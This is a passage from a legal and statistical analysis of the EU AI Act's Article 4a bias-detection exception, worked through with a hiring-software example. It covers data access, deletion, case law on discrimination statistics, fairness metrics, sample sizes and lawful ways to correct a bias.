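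A vendor that obtains valid consent from paid volunteers does not need Article 4a to lift the GDPR's ban. It should probably still meet the six conditions, because the amended Article 10(1) lists Article 4a(1) among the quality criteria for high-risk systems' data sets and makes no exception for data collected with consent.

### Whether an outside auditor may see the data

Condition (d) is the hardest to apply, because the Act does not define "other parties". On a strict reading, the term covers everyone outside the organisation, including auditors, cloud hosts and the employer's parent company. An employer could then never have an independent expert examine the data, although applicants are most likely to trust an independent result.

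A more flexible reading relies on the GDPR, under which a processor acting on a controller's instructions is not a third party. An auditor or cloud host with a suitable contract could then access the data. Condition (c) gives this reading some support because it refers to "authorised persons", not employees. But the legislators' choice of "other parties" over the GDPR's term, "third parties", counts against it.

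The toolkit by Punzi and colleagues shows how hard it is to decide whether third parties may access the data. Its questions on condition (d) treat auditors, vendors and cloud providers as outsiders whom the organisation must prevent from accessing the data, but its questions on condition (c) cover the confidentiality terms that bind third parties with access.

Until a court or regulator settles the point, the employer can avoid it by running the auditor's program itself. The auditor writes the program and tests it on invented records. The employer's analyst then runs it on the real records and gives the auditor only group totals, leaving out small groups. Recital 69 of the AI Act encourages this approach in general terms by mentioning technology that brings algorithms to the data, so that nobody has to copy or transmit it. But the auditor has to trust the employer to use complete and genuine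 data. Access logs and a fingerprint of the data file (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file) reduce the risk of later tampering but cannot prove that the original data was complete and genuine.

The same method lets the vendor and employer work together. The employer may not send the vendor a list of applicants with their ethnic origins, but it can report how many points each group loses on average from the deduction for long journeys. The vendor can then remove or change the deduction without knowing anyone's origin. If a correction requires each person's origin, the vendor could send its software to the employer for the employer's staff to run.

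Van Bekkum thinks the exception rules out large data-sharing platforms, but does not rule out obtaining anonymised data from a statistics office. He also suggests that a trusted third party that already holds the data could share them with the provider, so that the provider would not have to ask people directly. The third party would need its own legal basis for sharing identifiable data, and condition (d) would prohibit the sharing if it had collected the data under Article 4a.

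### When a bias counts as corrected

Condition (e) is easy to apply to software that changes only when the vendor updates it. The employer finds a gap, the vendor changes the software, and the employer runs the new version on the same applications. If the gap has closed, the employer deletes the data. It can reasonably keep the data until that second test, because before then nobody knows whether the correction has worked.

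Suppose instead that the vendor retrains the software every month on recruiters' latest choices. A gap that closed in March may reopen in June. The vendor might argue that it can never call the bias corrected, and so has to keep the data permanently.

That argument goes too far. Condition (e) also requires deletion when the retention period ends, even if the bias remains, and legislators removed "monitoring" from the original draft. But they cannot have meant to ban repeat tests, since the Act mentions systems whose output influences their future input. The best reading is that the employer may test again after a significant change, with a new sample, a new record and a new deletion date. This makes testing more expensive, and if different people answer each time, small changes in the gap will be hard to interpret.

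The article also does not cover tests that find no bias. There is then nothing to correct, so on the article's wording the employer could keep the data until the retention period ends. Strict necessity suggests that the employer should delete the data sooner, once it has checked the result.

### What counts as a bias

Neither the Act nor its preamble defines "bias". Van Bekkum gives three examples to show how broadly the word could apply: a software error that misallocated seats after a German state election, training data with too many men, and a dating app with few users of certain ethnic origins. Dictionary definitions also include personal prejudice and simple preference.

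Article 4a limits the exception to biases that are likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. A bias in software that decides who gets a job interview easily meets that test, but a music app that gives Catholics slightly worse recommendations would have difficulty meeting it. The requirement of strict necessity excludes many other cases, such as using data on voters' religion to find an arithmetical mistake in an election result, because the mistake can be found without that data.

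The article refers to "possible" biases, so an employer does not have to prove that its software discriminates before testing it. It should still have a specific concern, such as low interview rates in certain districts or a feature that could act as a proxy. Without one, it will find it hard to explain why it needs data on religion as well as ethnic origin.

Van Bekkum sees some sense in not specifying which biases a vendor must look for, because the risks differ between a hospital and a recruiter, but warns that small vendors may lack the expertise to decide this themselves. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for procedures to detect bias and proxy discrimination. The standards for high-risk systems are late, and the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union cite the delay as one reason for amending the Act.

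### The objections and how the final law deals with them

The European Disability Forum (EDF), which represents disabled people's organisations, calls the exception's safeguards weak and the permission too broad in *A briefing explaining the AI omnibus deal and its proposed changes*. The briefing also reports objections from networks of equality bodies and human rights institutions, which fear that large-scale collection of sensitive data will become normal. More than 80 children's rights, family and mental health organisations and experts asked legislators to keep children's data out of Article 4a.

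| Who | Request or criticism | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| EDPB and EDPS | Require strict necessity from everyone | Accepted |
| EDPB and EDPS | Limit use outside high-risk systems to sufficiently serious risks | Partly accepted: the bias must be likely to have one of the listed effects |
| EDPB and EDPS | Give examples of systems that are not high-risk but justify the exception | One example, scoring for permits and licences |
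| EDPB and EDPS | Clarify whether paragraph 2 creates a duty to test | It does not |
| EDF | People lose the right to refuse | No consent requirement, but the GDPR's right to object may apply |
| Children's organisations | Exclude children's data | Not accepted |
| Van Bekkum | Deployers could not use the 2024 exception | They now can |
| Van Bekkum | The 2024 exception covered only development data | Still so for providers of high-risk systems, but not under paragraph 2 |

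EDF's most persuasive point is that organisations judge their own compliance. An employer decides for itself whether there may be a bias, whether it needs sensitive data, and whether it has kept within the limits. Article 4a does not require it to ask a regulator first. EDF argues that a ban on reuse achieves little if no one checks whether companies obey it.

But EDF also insists that organisations must find and correct bias against disabled people, and would prefer stronger duties on AI developers and users. A company under a stronger duty would often need the same data, because CVs rarely mention disability and few public registers could supply reliable totals. EDF's objection is therefore a better argument for inspections than for abolishing the exception. The EDPB and EDPS say in their opinion that data protection authorities should be the main supervisors of processing under Article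 4a. In the EDPB's announcement of the opinion, its chair, Anu Talus, said these authorities must keep a central role wherever AI involves personal data.

EDF also fears that companies will use "correction" to get valuable training data for free. For example, a speech recognition system that fails people with unusual speech patterns may improve only if the developer trains it on recordings of them. The developer could describe this as correcting a bias, though it would also be making a better product to sell. Article 4a does not require the developer to pay the people recorded or give them a say. Strict necessity should rule out taking recordings without asking where enough people would volunteer on fair terms, but no court has yet ruled on this.

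EDF says that industry was the main force behind the wider exception, but industry is not wholly satisfied either. In June 2026 Stephan Geering, who is responsible for privacy and trustworthy AI at the education technology company Blackboard, said that "the balance isn't quite right yet" (Roccia 2026, *A view from Brussels*). Roccia does not report what Geering would change.

### The guidelines that have yet to appear

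The Commission and the EDPB have promised joint guidelines on how the AI Act and the GDPR interact. These could settle several open questions, but they are late. In November 2025 the head of the EDPS, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, expected them in early 2026 (Bertuzzi and Brandstätter, 2025, *Guidelines on EU AI Act and GDPR interplay ready early next year*). In March 2026 an official promised a draft in the coming months, without waiting for the changes to the AI Act (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won’t wait for amendments*).

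In June Roccia wrote that a draft of the guidelines could come soon and a final version by the end of the year. An EDPB legal officer had told a conference in Dublin that the guidelines would cover bias detection and include concrete examples. No draft seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The employer should check again before it starts a test, and until then follow the stricter reading of condition (d) wherever the cost is reasonable.

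### How the vendor could test its data

Suppose the vendor runs its own job site and has built a test set from CVs uploaded there, each labelled "suitable" or "unsuitable" by a recruiter in the past. The vendor suspects that the recruiters were harsher on ethnic minorities, a bias that the software would repeat.

The vendor picks a random sample of these people, explains the test and asks for their ethnic origin. It can then compare the verdicts on minority and majority applicants with similar qualifications. Paragraph 1 covers this, because the vendor is examining a data set that it uses to develop a high-risk system. The vendor must not reuse the answers in a new product, such as a tool that advises customers on the diversity of their applicants, even if it removes the names first.

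Many vendors build ranking software on another company's language model without training it further. For these vendors, Article 10(6) applies the data-quality rules and Article 4a(1) only to their testing data. Punzi and colleagues note that these vendors may know little about how the model works or what data went into it. The amended Article 25(4) requires a written agreement in which the model's supplier commits to providing the information and technical access the vendor needs to comply. The supplier can also test the model under Article 4a(2) and share aggregate results with the vendor.

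### How the employer could test its ranking

The employer first tests for bias without sensitive data. Matched fictitious applications show no effect of applicants' names, but applicants from Northgate, the district with the larger minority population, get interviews less often than those from Southgate. The statistics office cannot supply group totals before the hiring round ends. The employer now has a specific suspicion that minority applicants do worse, and no way to check it without sensitive data.

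It wants to be able to detect a gap of five percentage points, which requires about 2,600 answers. It expects 65% of people to reply, so it asks 4,000 randomly chosen applicants. It asks them when they apply, before anyone knows who will get an interview, so that disappointment cannot affect who answers. On the form, it explains the purpose, states that answering is voluntary, and promises that recruiters will never see the answer.

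The employer could enter the test in its GDPR records as follows:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | 11 January 2027, before collection begins |
| System and role | High-risk software for ranking applicants; the employer is the deployer |
| Suspected bias | Lower interview rates for ethnic minority applicants, possibly because of the deduction for long journeys; risk of indirect discrimination under Directive 2000/43 |
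| Legal basis | GDPR, Articles 6(1)(f) and 9(2)(g); AI Act, Article 4a(2) |
| Why other data will not do | Matched applications cannot detect the effect of where people live. Area statistics describe districts, not applicants. The statistics office cannot deliver totals in time. The employer has no real sample on which to base synthetic data. |
| Why this amount is strictly necessary | One question to 4,000 of 10,000 applicants. About 2,600 answers give an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 15% and 20%. No data on religion, health or sexual orientation. |
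| Access | Two named analysts who take no part in hiring and have signed confidentiality undertakings; the data protection officer reviews the access log every week |
| Security | Separate encrypted server with exports blocked; random codes replace names; the data protection officer holds the key |
| Other parties | None. The employer hosts the form and the server itself. The vendor receives group totals only, with none for groups of fewer than ten. |
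| Deletion | When a corrected version passes a second test, or on 30 June 2027, whichever comes first. If the test finds no gap, within 14 days of the checked result. Backups included. |
| Kept after deletion | Group totals, analysis program and deletion log |

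## Defining groups and measuring differences between them

The employer plans to compare interview rates for ethnic minority applicants and everyone else. It has to decide who counts as a minority applicant before it writes the question on its form, because the same ranking can show a large gap under one definition and hardly any under another.

### Choosing the groups

Asking people is usually the best way to find out their ethnic origin. A 2021 guidance note on equality data from a European Commission expert group recommends letting people identify themselves, keeping the question voluntary and consulting the communities concerned about the categories. People should also be able to choose more than one group. If an applicant ticks both "Roma" and "Hungarian", the employer needs a rule for counting that person and should write it down before seeing any results. One simple rule is to compare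 everyone who ticked "Roma" with everyone who did not.

The categories must be specific enough to reveal the suspected problem. The Irish census, for example, has separate boxes for Irish Travellers and Roma, neither of whom could be identified from a single "white" category.

Researchers who study prejudice sometimes record how others classify a person, because a recruiter who thinks an applicant looks Roma may treat her worse however she would identify herself on a form. This is less useful to the employer, because the software doesn't process applicants' appearance.

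Country of birth is a common substitute, since many statistics offices record it and applicants may find the question less intrusive. But it classifies a Roma applicant whose family has lived in Slovakia for centuries as part of the majority, and a child born in Jakarta to Dutch diplomats as a migrant. Asking where an applicant's parents were born identifies the second generation but not the third. These errors tend to shrink the measured gap, as wrong guesses from names can.

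In France, the Constitutional Council's 2007 ruling on ethnic statistics may leave the employer little choice. The Council's commentary gives names, geographic origin and previous nationality as examples of the objective data that studies may use, and it also accepts questions about a person's sense of belonging. It excludes a predefined list of ethnic or racial categories, which the employer's form would contain.

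The list of groups can also vary between countries because national laws protect different attributes. Ruohonen (2024), in *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations*, notes that Belgium, Croatia, Finland and France also protect trade union membership. He criticises fairness research for often comparing only one advantaged group with one disadvantaged group, when the law lists many grounds and several can affect the same person.

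### Calculating the gap

Suppose, to begin with, that all 10,000 applicants state their ethnic origin. Group A is the majority and group B consists of ethnic minorities.

| | Applicants | Invited to interview | Interview rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 8,000 | 2,000 | 25% |
| Group B | 2,000 | 360 | 18% |

The difference is 7 percentage points. The ratio is 18/25 = 0.72, so an applicant from group B is 28% less likely to get an interview. The employer should report both figures, because either alone can mislead. With interview rates of 2.5% and 1.8%, the ratio would still be 0.72, but the difference would be only 0.7 percentage points.

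Chance alone can produce a gap, so the employer also needs a margin of error. For a 95% confidence interval, with p as a group's interview rate and n as its number of applicants, the margin is:

1.96 × √( pA(1 − pA)/nA + pB(1 − pB)/nB )

Here that gives 1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75/8,000 + 0.18 × 0.82/2,000) = 0.019, or about 2 points, so the interval runs from about 5 to 9 points.

A margin of error is useful even when everyone has answered. The gap in this hiring round is exactly 7 points, but the employer also wants to know whether the ranking process would produce a similar gap next time. If the process gave both groups the same chance, a gap this large would almost never occur among so many applicants.

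Some people will leave the question blank. The employer still knows which of them got interviews, so it can calculate how much their answers could change the gap. Suppose another 500 people apply without answering, and 100 of them get interviews. The gap would be smallest if those 100 all belonged to group B and the 400 rejected applicants all belonged to group A. The rates would then be 23.8% for A and 21.9% for B, a gap of 1.9 points. The gap would be largest if the 100 all belonged to A and the 400 all belonged to B. The rates would then be 25.9% for A and 15% for B, a gap of 10.9 points.

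Neither extreme is likely, but group B does worse under both. The employer expects 35% non-response in its real survey, and at that rate the same calculation would not show which group did worse. The employer would then have to check whether people who answered resemble those who did not, for example in their district, the job they applied for and their interview rate.

### What the Court of Justice looks for in statistics

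EU law has no fixed threshold at which a difference in selection rates counts as evidence of discrimination. In the United States, guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978 generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The employer's ratio of 0.72 would fall below that threshold.

The leading case is Seymour-Smith (C-167/97, 1999). UK law let employees claim unfair dismissal only after two years with the same employer, a condition that 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met in 1985. The Court thought these figures did not, on their face, show that a considerably smaller percentage of women could meet it. But it added that a smaller gap could be evidence of sex discrimination if it stayed fairly constant over a long period. National courts had to check that the statistics covered enough people and did not reflect chance or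 short-term events. When the case returned to the UK, a majority of the House of Lords considered the persistent gap large enough, but held that the government had justified the rule.

Older case law used the phrase "considerably smaller percentage". Under the directives of 2000, the test is instead whether a rule "would put" a group at a particular disadvantage, so a court can sometimes recognise an obvious disadvantage without statistics. The effect of software with thousands of features is rarely obvious, so statistics will normally matter.

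The 2022 case TGSS (C-389/20) shows why a single threshold would work badly. Spain excluded domestic workers from unemployment insurance, which affected 4.72% of female employees and 0.21% of male employees. The Court considered that such figures indicated a particular disadvantage for women, and it did not accept Spain's justification.

| | Share who avoided the disadvantage | Difference | Ratio of those shares | Ratio of shares who suffered it |
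|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seymour-Smith | Women 68.9%, men 77.4% | 8.5 points | 0.89 | 1.4 |
| TGSS | Women 95.3%, men 99.8% | 4.5 points | 0.95 | 22 |
| The employer's ranking | Group B 18%, group A 25% | 7 points | 0.72 | 1.1 |

The four-fifths rule would not have flagged the Spanish exclusion, because most employees of both sexes were unaffected by it. A threshold of five percentage points would not have flagged it either, but would have flagged the British rule that the Court found doubtful. The difference in the employer's figures looks serious as a ratio of interview rates and trivial as a ratio of rejection rates. A court would probably take the interview rates seriously, because applicants are competing for interviews and the numbers are large, but no formula can establish that result.

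An employer can face statistical evidence in court even if it has never calculated any statistics. In Schuch-Ghannadan (C-274/18, 2019), a case on fixed-term contracts at the Medical University of Vienna, the Court held that a worker without access to figures on the staff concerned could rely on general labour-market data.

Courts must also decide whom to compare. They normally start with everyone to whom the rule applies, which in Seymour-Smith was the workforce, and then compare the proportions of each group that the rule helps and harms. Raw counts can't replace these proportions because they also depend on the size of each group. Of the employer's 7,640 rejected applicants, 6,000 belong to group A because more people from that group applied.

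A rule can indirectly discriminate against a group even if most of the people who benefit from it belong to that group. KfH, a German dialysis provider, paid overtime supplements only for hours beyond a full-time schedule, which put part-time staff at a disadvantage. Women made up about 85% of the part-time staff but also 68% of the full-time staff. In 2024 the Court held (C-184/22 and C-185/22) that the female majority among full-time staff did not rule out indirect discrimination against women.

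### When splitting the figures is fair

The employer advertised more than one job. Suppose there were two, and it splits the same 10,000 applicants between them:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Job X | 1,800 of 6,000 invited (30%) | 240 of 800 invited (30%) |
| Job Y | 200 of 2,000 invited (10%) | 120 of 1,200 invited (10%) |
| Both jobs | 2,000 of 8,000 invited (25%) | 360 of 2,000 invited (18%) |

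The gap disappears. Job Y was harder for everyone to get, and 60% of group B applied for it, compared with 25% of group A.

A good legal argument supports this split. In Royal Copenhagen (C-400/93, 1995), an equal pay case about a Danish ceramics company, the Court required the groups being compared to include all workers in a comparable situation, taking account of the nature of the work, training and working conditions. The groups also had to be fairly large and not arbitrarily chosen. Applicants for job X compete only with one another. If they chose the job freely and the complaint is about how the software ranks them, comparing them with applicants for job Y gives a court little useful evidence.

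Splitting applicants by job hides a disadvantage if the employer influenced who applied for which job. Its website may have recommended job Y to people with foreign diplomas, or an unnecessary language requirement may have discouraged group B from applying for job X. The relevant practice is then the recommendation or the requirement, and the comparison covers everyone it could have affected, including some who never applied.

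A split can also conceal the very rule that causes the harm. Suppose instead that the employer had only one vacancy type and divided the applicants by their journey to work:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 45 minutes | 1,986 of 6,800 invited (29%) | 350 of 1,200 invited (29%) |
| Over 45 minutes | 14 of 1,200 invited (1%) | 10 of 800 invited (1%) |
| All journeys | 2,000 of 8,000 invited (25%) | 360 of 2,000 invited (18%) |

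The arithmetic is the same as before, and the gap again disappears within each row. But the software deducts points for long journeys, and an applicant from group B would challenge that deduction. Comparing only people with equal journeys assumes the deduction is acceptable, when the employer still has to justify it.

The employer should therefore avoid splitting the results by any factor that the software uses to score applicants, or that the employer's own conduct has shaped, unless it can justify that factor separately. It should publish the overall figures beside any split. Totals can also hide a difference between groups. Group B might have a lower success rate than group A for both jobs and still match it overall, if a larger share of group B applied for the job that is easier to get.

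### Turning the comparison into a metric

Computer scientists express comparisons like these as fairness metrics. The simplest, demographic parity, requires equal interview rates:

P(invited | group A) = P(invited | group B)

The ranking fails this by 7 points. Demographic parity ignores qualifications, so other metrics look at mistakes instead. Equal error rates require the software to invite the same share of suitable applicants from each group, and the same share of unsuitable ones:

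P(invited | suitable, A) = P(invited | suitable, B)

P(invited | unsuitable, A) = P(invited | unsuitable, B)

To calculate them, someone has to decide who was suitable. Suppose experts reread every application and reach these verdicts:

| | Suitable | Of these, invited | Unsuitable | Of these, invited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 3,200 | 1,600 (50%) | 4,800 | 400 (8.3%) |
| Group B | 464 | 232 (50%) | 1,536 | 128 (8.3%) |

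The error rates are identical, so the software passes this test but fails demographic parity. Whenever the experts find different proportions of suitable people in the two groups, software can satisfy both metrics only if it invites suitable and unsuitable people at the same rate.

Equal error rates are also only as fair as the verdicts used to calculate them. Suppose the experts wrongly marked 136 suitable applicants from group B as unsuitable, and the software rejected all of them. The software would then have invited only 232 of the 600 suitable applicants in group B, or 39%, compared with 50% in group A. Most vendors do not have fresh expert verdicts and instead use old recruitment decisions, which may contain the bias they are testing for.

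Meding warns that these conflicts allow "fairness hacking", where a company tries several metrics and reports the one that makes its system look fair. The employer can guard against this by choosing its metrics, groups and splits before it collects any data.

### Whether the law should have a standard metric

In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, the Oxford researchers Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell propose conditional demographic disparity as a standard starting point. It begins with a group's share of the people rejected, minus its share of the people invited:

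DD = P(group B | rejected) − P(group B | invited)

Group B makes up 1,640 of the 7,640 rejected applicants (21.5%) and 360 of the 2,360 invited (15.3%), so its demographic disparity is 6.2 points. The conditional version repeats the calculation within each subgroup, such as each job. A common way to combine the results is to weight each subgroup by its number of applicants:

CDD = (nX × DDX + nY × DDY) / (nX + nY)

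For job X, group B makes up 11.8% of those rejected and 11.8% of those invited. For job Y, it makes up 37.5% of each. The disparity is zero for each job, so the conditional disparity is (6,800 × 0 + 3,200 × 0)/10,000 = 0.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argue that the Court's approach to statistics has been inconsistent and relied heavily on judges' intuition. Intuition worked tolerably when people could recognise discrimination from experience, but software can disadvantage groups in ways nobody would think to look for. A standard measure would give claimants, companies and courts comparable figures. They chose this measure because it covers both the people who lose and the people who benefit, as the Court did in its best-reasoned cases. They do not propose a threshold for illegality, and they leave courts to decide which subgroups are legitimate.

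Hilde Weerts, Raphaële Xenidis and colleagues are more sceptical of metrics in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023), whose subtitle describes the law as "not a decision tree". Someone has to decide which people are comparable, what counts as a disadvantage and whether it is justified. These legal and moral judgments depend on the case, and a metric can only reflect those already made.

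The journey-time table supports the critics. Its conditional disparity is also practically zero, though a rule that may be unlawful produces the entire gap. The metric alone cannot distinguish the harmless split from the harmful one. But this is a reason not to decide the case on the metric alone, which its inventors do not suggest either. A bad split would be easier to spot if companies had to disclose, in a standard format, the overall disparity and every factor they had adjusted for. Van Bekkum notes that the weight a provider must give fairness metrics when assessing legal risk is still controversial, so the employer should give any court or regulator the underlying table along with the metric.

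### How much data is enough

The GDPR and the requirement of strict necessity push the employer towards a small sample, while statistics push it towards a large one. Suppose each random sample happens to show the true interview rates:

| Answers | From group A | From group B | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 7 points, plus or minus 1.9 |
| 2,600 | 2,080 | 520 | 7 points, plus or minus 3.8 |
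| 2,000 | 1,600 | 400 | 7 points, plus or minus 4.3 |
| 400 | 320 | 80 | 7 points, plus or minus 9.7 |

With 400 answers, a 4% sample, the interval runs from about minus 3 to plus 17 points, so group B might be doing slightly better than group A or far worse. The employer would find it hard to defend collecting 400 people's ethnic origins as strictly necessary, because the data could not achieve their purpose. With 2,000 answers, a 20% sample, the interval excludes zero. Asking the other 8,000 applicants would narrow the margin but add little to the decision to investigate.

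Halving a margin of error takes four times as many answers. The smaller group contributes most of the uncertainty. In the 20% sample, the 400 people from group B account for about three-quarters of it, so extra answers from group A hardly help.

Splitting the sample by job makes the estimates much less precise. The 20% sample would contain about 160 people from group B who applied for job X, and the margin of error for that job would be nearly 8 points. Equal rates in the sample would therefore not rule out a true gap of 7 points. If the employer expects to defend its ranking job by job, it has to allow for this when it decides how many people to ask.

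### Small groups and combinations

Group B itself contains different minorities. Suppose 1,000 of its members belong to one minority, of whom 260 got interviews, and 1,000 to another, of whom 100 did. The interview rates are 26% and 10%, so the combined rate of 18% understates the problem for the second minority and wrongly indicates one for the first. The employer should separate the groups wherever they are large enough to measure separately, and merge them only if it has reason to think that the software treats them alike.

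Groups defined by a combination of attributes are even smaller. If 60 women over 50 from group B apply and six get interviews, their rate is 10%, with a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 20%. (This is a Wilson interval, because the formula above is unreliable for such small numbers.) That is clearly below group A's 25%. But a 20% sample might include only 12 of these women, one of whom got an interview, and the interval would then be about 1.5% to 35%.

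Testing many small groups also produces false alarms. If the software is fair and the employer makes 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one gap will appear "significant". The employer can require stronger evidence for each comparison, or test only a few combinations, chosen in advance, that it has a specific reason to suspect. After Parris, a court may refuse to treat a combination as a separate ground, but a gap among older minority women can still help the employer find a rule that harms women, older people or minorities generally.

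Combining answers from several hiring rounds often works better than asking more people in one round. Five rounds with 400 answers each give the same precision as one with 2,000, if the software and the mix of jobs have not changed much. The employer can delete the individual answers after each round and keep the group totals, unless a total is so small that it identifies someone. Combining rounds also fits Seymour-Smith, where the Court was willing to consider a modest gap that persisted for years.

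### The draft European standard on bias

A European standard on managing bias in AI systems, prEN 18283, may eventually give vendors more detailed instructions. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are developing it at the European Commission's request. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) describes its scope as bias in data and bias from algorithm design choices. A companion standard, prEN 18284, covers the quality of data sets, including how to measure whether they are representative.

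The standard is still a draft. According to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*, a working version circulated in March 2026, and the trade union confederation used a five-week consultation to propose more guidance on reducing bias. The drafters then aimed to send a version to the Commission by 15 June, before a public enquiry in which national standards bodies vote and comment. The German standards body's project page, DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lists a draft dated November 2026, which suggests that the enquiry has started or will start soon.

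The bias standard may still change considerably. ETUC reports that the draft standard on quality management drew 1,288 comments during its enquiry and failed to win enough votes. But CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure that skips the final vote after a successful enquiry and leaves comments for the next edition. If the bias standard takes that route, its first edition could appear sooner but with known weaknesses. On 27 November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked for more openness in how such standards are developed, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

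A high-risk system that conforms to a harmonised standard listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the AI Act requirements that the standard covers. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in an October 2026 update, counted only one published standard for the Act, on quality management. Until the bias standard is published, vendors can take methods from older documents such as CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023* (2023), a technical report on measuring bias. *Standardised bias?*, an article on the limits of European standards bodies, also mentions a 2024 technical specification on treating unwanted bias. Following either document does not create a presumption of conformity with the Act.

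Even the finished standard will not protect the employer from a discrimination claim, because the presumption of conformity covers the AI Act, not the equality directives. The draft's scope refers to bias that the provider and deployer do not want "according to their specification of the AI system". A vendor could specify that the software should deduct ten points from applicants with long journeys, and the deduction would then be working as specified. A court applying Directive 2000/43 would still ask whom the deduction harmed and whether the employer could justify it.

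## Choosing a lawful correction

Suppose the survey confirms that minority applicants get fewer interviews, and the employer cannot justify the rule behind the gap. The vendor then has to change the software. Article 4a lets the vendor and the employer process data on ethnic origin to correct a bias as well as to detect it, but the equality directives still govern whether they may treat applicants differently because of their origin. A correction could therefore meet every condition of Article 4a and still discriminate directly against the applicants who lose points.

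The same is true of sex. The employer may record it without an exception, but adding two points to every woman's score would still be direct discrimination against men unless equality law allowed it. Ruohonen concludes from several recruitment scenarios that developers can lawfully correct bias under EU rules, but he is referring to collecting more representative data, which is easier to justify legally than ranking people differently.

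### Finding the cause first

TU Eindhoven's *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), a study for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, describes two main technical causes of a gap between groups. The software may predict less accurately for one group, often because it has too little useful data on that group. Or the outcome it predicts may be linked to a protected attribute, because past decisions were biased, because the outcome is a poor measure of what the organisation wants to know, or because society is unequal.

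Computer scientists have proposed hundreds of corrections, but most ignore the cause of the gap between groups. They aim to produce the most accurate software that keeps the gap below a chosen limit. If the software misjudges foreign diplomas because its training data included very few, such a limit will not supply the information needed to assess them correctly. None of the 14 Dutch data professionals interviewed for the study used these methods, and several were reluctant to. The sample is small, but the interviewers had chosen people who work on responsible algorithms.

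The Institute's own guidance, College voor de Rechten van de Mens' *Onderzoek kwantitatieve methoden om algoritmische discriminatie te meten en te voorkomen* (2026), adds that an organisation that cannot find a way to remove an unjustified disadvantage may not use the algorithm.

The Court of Justice has not ruled on any of the usual corrections, so the last column of this table is an estimate based on its older cases.

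| Correction | Attribute used in development? | Attribute used to judge a person? | Risk of direct discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering better data | Sometimes, to decide whose data to collect | No | Very low |
| Dropping or changing a feature | Only to find the feature | No | Low |
| Reweighting training data | Yes | No | Low to moderate |
| Adding a fairness constraint | Yes | Usually not | Moderate |
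| Setting score thresholds by group | Yes | Yes | High |

### Gathering better data

More data will not help if it repeats the same mistake. Another 100,000 verdicts from biased recruiters would only make the software reproduce their bias more precisely. The vendor needs a better measure of suitability, such as results on a work sample that assessors mark without seeing names. TU Eindhoven gives a similar example from healthcare, in which software is meant to find the patients with the greatest needs but predicts their costs. People who have trouble getting care cost less, so the developer should predict a direct measure of health.

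The employer can interview a few randomly chosen applicants from the bottom of the ranking, because otherwise nobody learns whether the software was wrong about them.

If the software's only problem is that it is less accurate for minority applicants, the vendor can collect more CVs from them. The vendor uses ethnic origin to decide whom to ask, but the finished software never receives that information. Improving accuracy for one group need not reduce it for anyone else. A majority applicant would struggle to identify any less favourable treatment.

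### Dropping or changing a feature

In the running case, the obvious correction is to remove the ten-point deduction for long journeys, since the employer can ask applicants about travel instead. Removing it takes an advantage away from all applicants who live nearby, whatever their origin.

The European Court of Justice accepted something similar in *Badeck and Others* (C-158/97, 2000), a challenge to an equality law for public employers in the German state of Hesse. The law required them to count relevant skills gained by caring for children or relatives, and not to mark staff down for part-time work or career breaks taken for family reasons. In its press release, the Court observed that such criteria generally favour women but are neutrally worded, so men can benefit too.

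Even if the vendor drops a feature, the software may reconstruct it from other data, as it can with a deleted sex column. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2024) warn in *The Neutrality Fallacy* that removing useful features can also make the software less accurate. The vendor has to repeat the test after the change.

Adding a feature to favour a group is riskier. If the vendor gave five extra points to everyone from Northgate because many residents belong to a minority, ethnic origin would be the reason for the rule, as it may have been for placing the electricity meters high up in CHEZ. A majority applicant from Southgate could make the same argument as the shopkeeper in that case.

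### Reweighting the training data

Here the vendor keeps the old records but makes some count for more than others in training. A standard method divides the number of records that one would expect if both groups had the same success rate by the actual number. In this invented set of 1,000 past applications, recruiters marked 450 as suitable, or 45%:

| | Actual | Expected at 45% for both groups | Weight |
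|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, suitable | 400 | 360 | 0.90 |
| Group A, unsuitable | 400 | 440 | 1.10 |
| Group B, suitable | 50 | 90 | 1.80 |
| Group B, unsuitable | 150 | 110 | 0.73 |

A suitable applicant from group B now counts twice as much in training as one from group A, so the software no longer learns that group B is less often suitable. Simpler versions copy records from the smaller group so that mistakes about that group count more.

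The vendor has a good defence against a claim of direct discrimination, because two applicants with identical CVs still get identical scores. Weerts and colleagues cite the American legal scholar Pauline Kim, who sees such methods as removing bias from an otherwise unfair process. But a majority applicant who loses an interview could argue that the vendor chose the weights because of ethnic origin. That argument is stronger if the old verdicts were sound, because the method assumes that both groups are equally suitable. If group B really had less relevant experience, the weights would give it an advantage that its members' qualifications do not explain.

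Reweighting can also distort the scores. Weerts and colleagues describe a model that predicts a cancer more common in women. If the developer adds female patients to improve accuracy for women, the share of patients in the data who have the cancer rises, and the model may overstate everyone's risk.

### Adding a fairness constraint

During ordinary training, software looks for the formula that makes the fewest mistakes. A fairness constraint also makes it pay for a gap between groups:

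total cost = error rate + λ × gap in interview rates

The vendor chooses λ, the weight given to each percentage point of gap when the gap is added to the error rate. Suppose one version has 29% errors and a gap of 7 points, and another has 30% errors and a gap of 2. If λ is 0.1, their totals are 29.7 and 30.2, so training favours the first version. If λ is 0.5, the totals are 32.5 and 31, and training favours the second.

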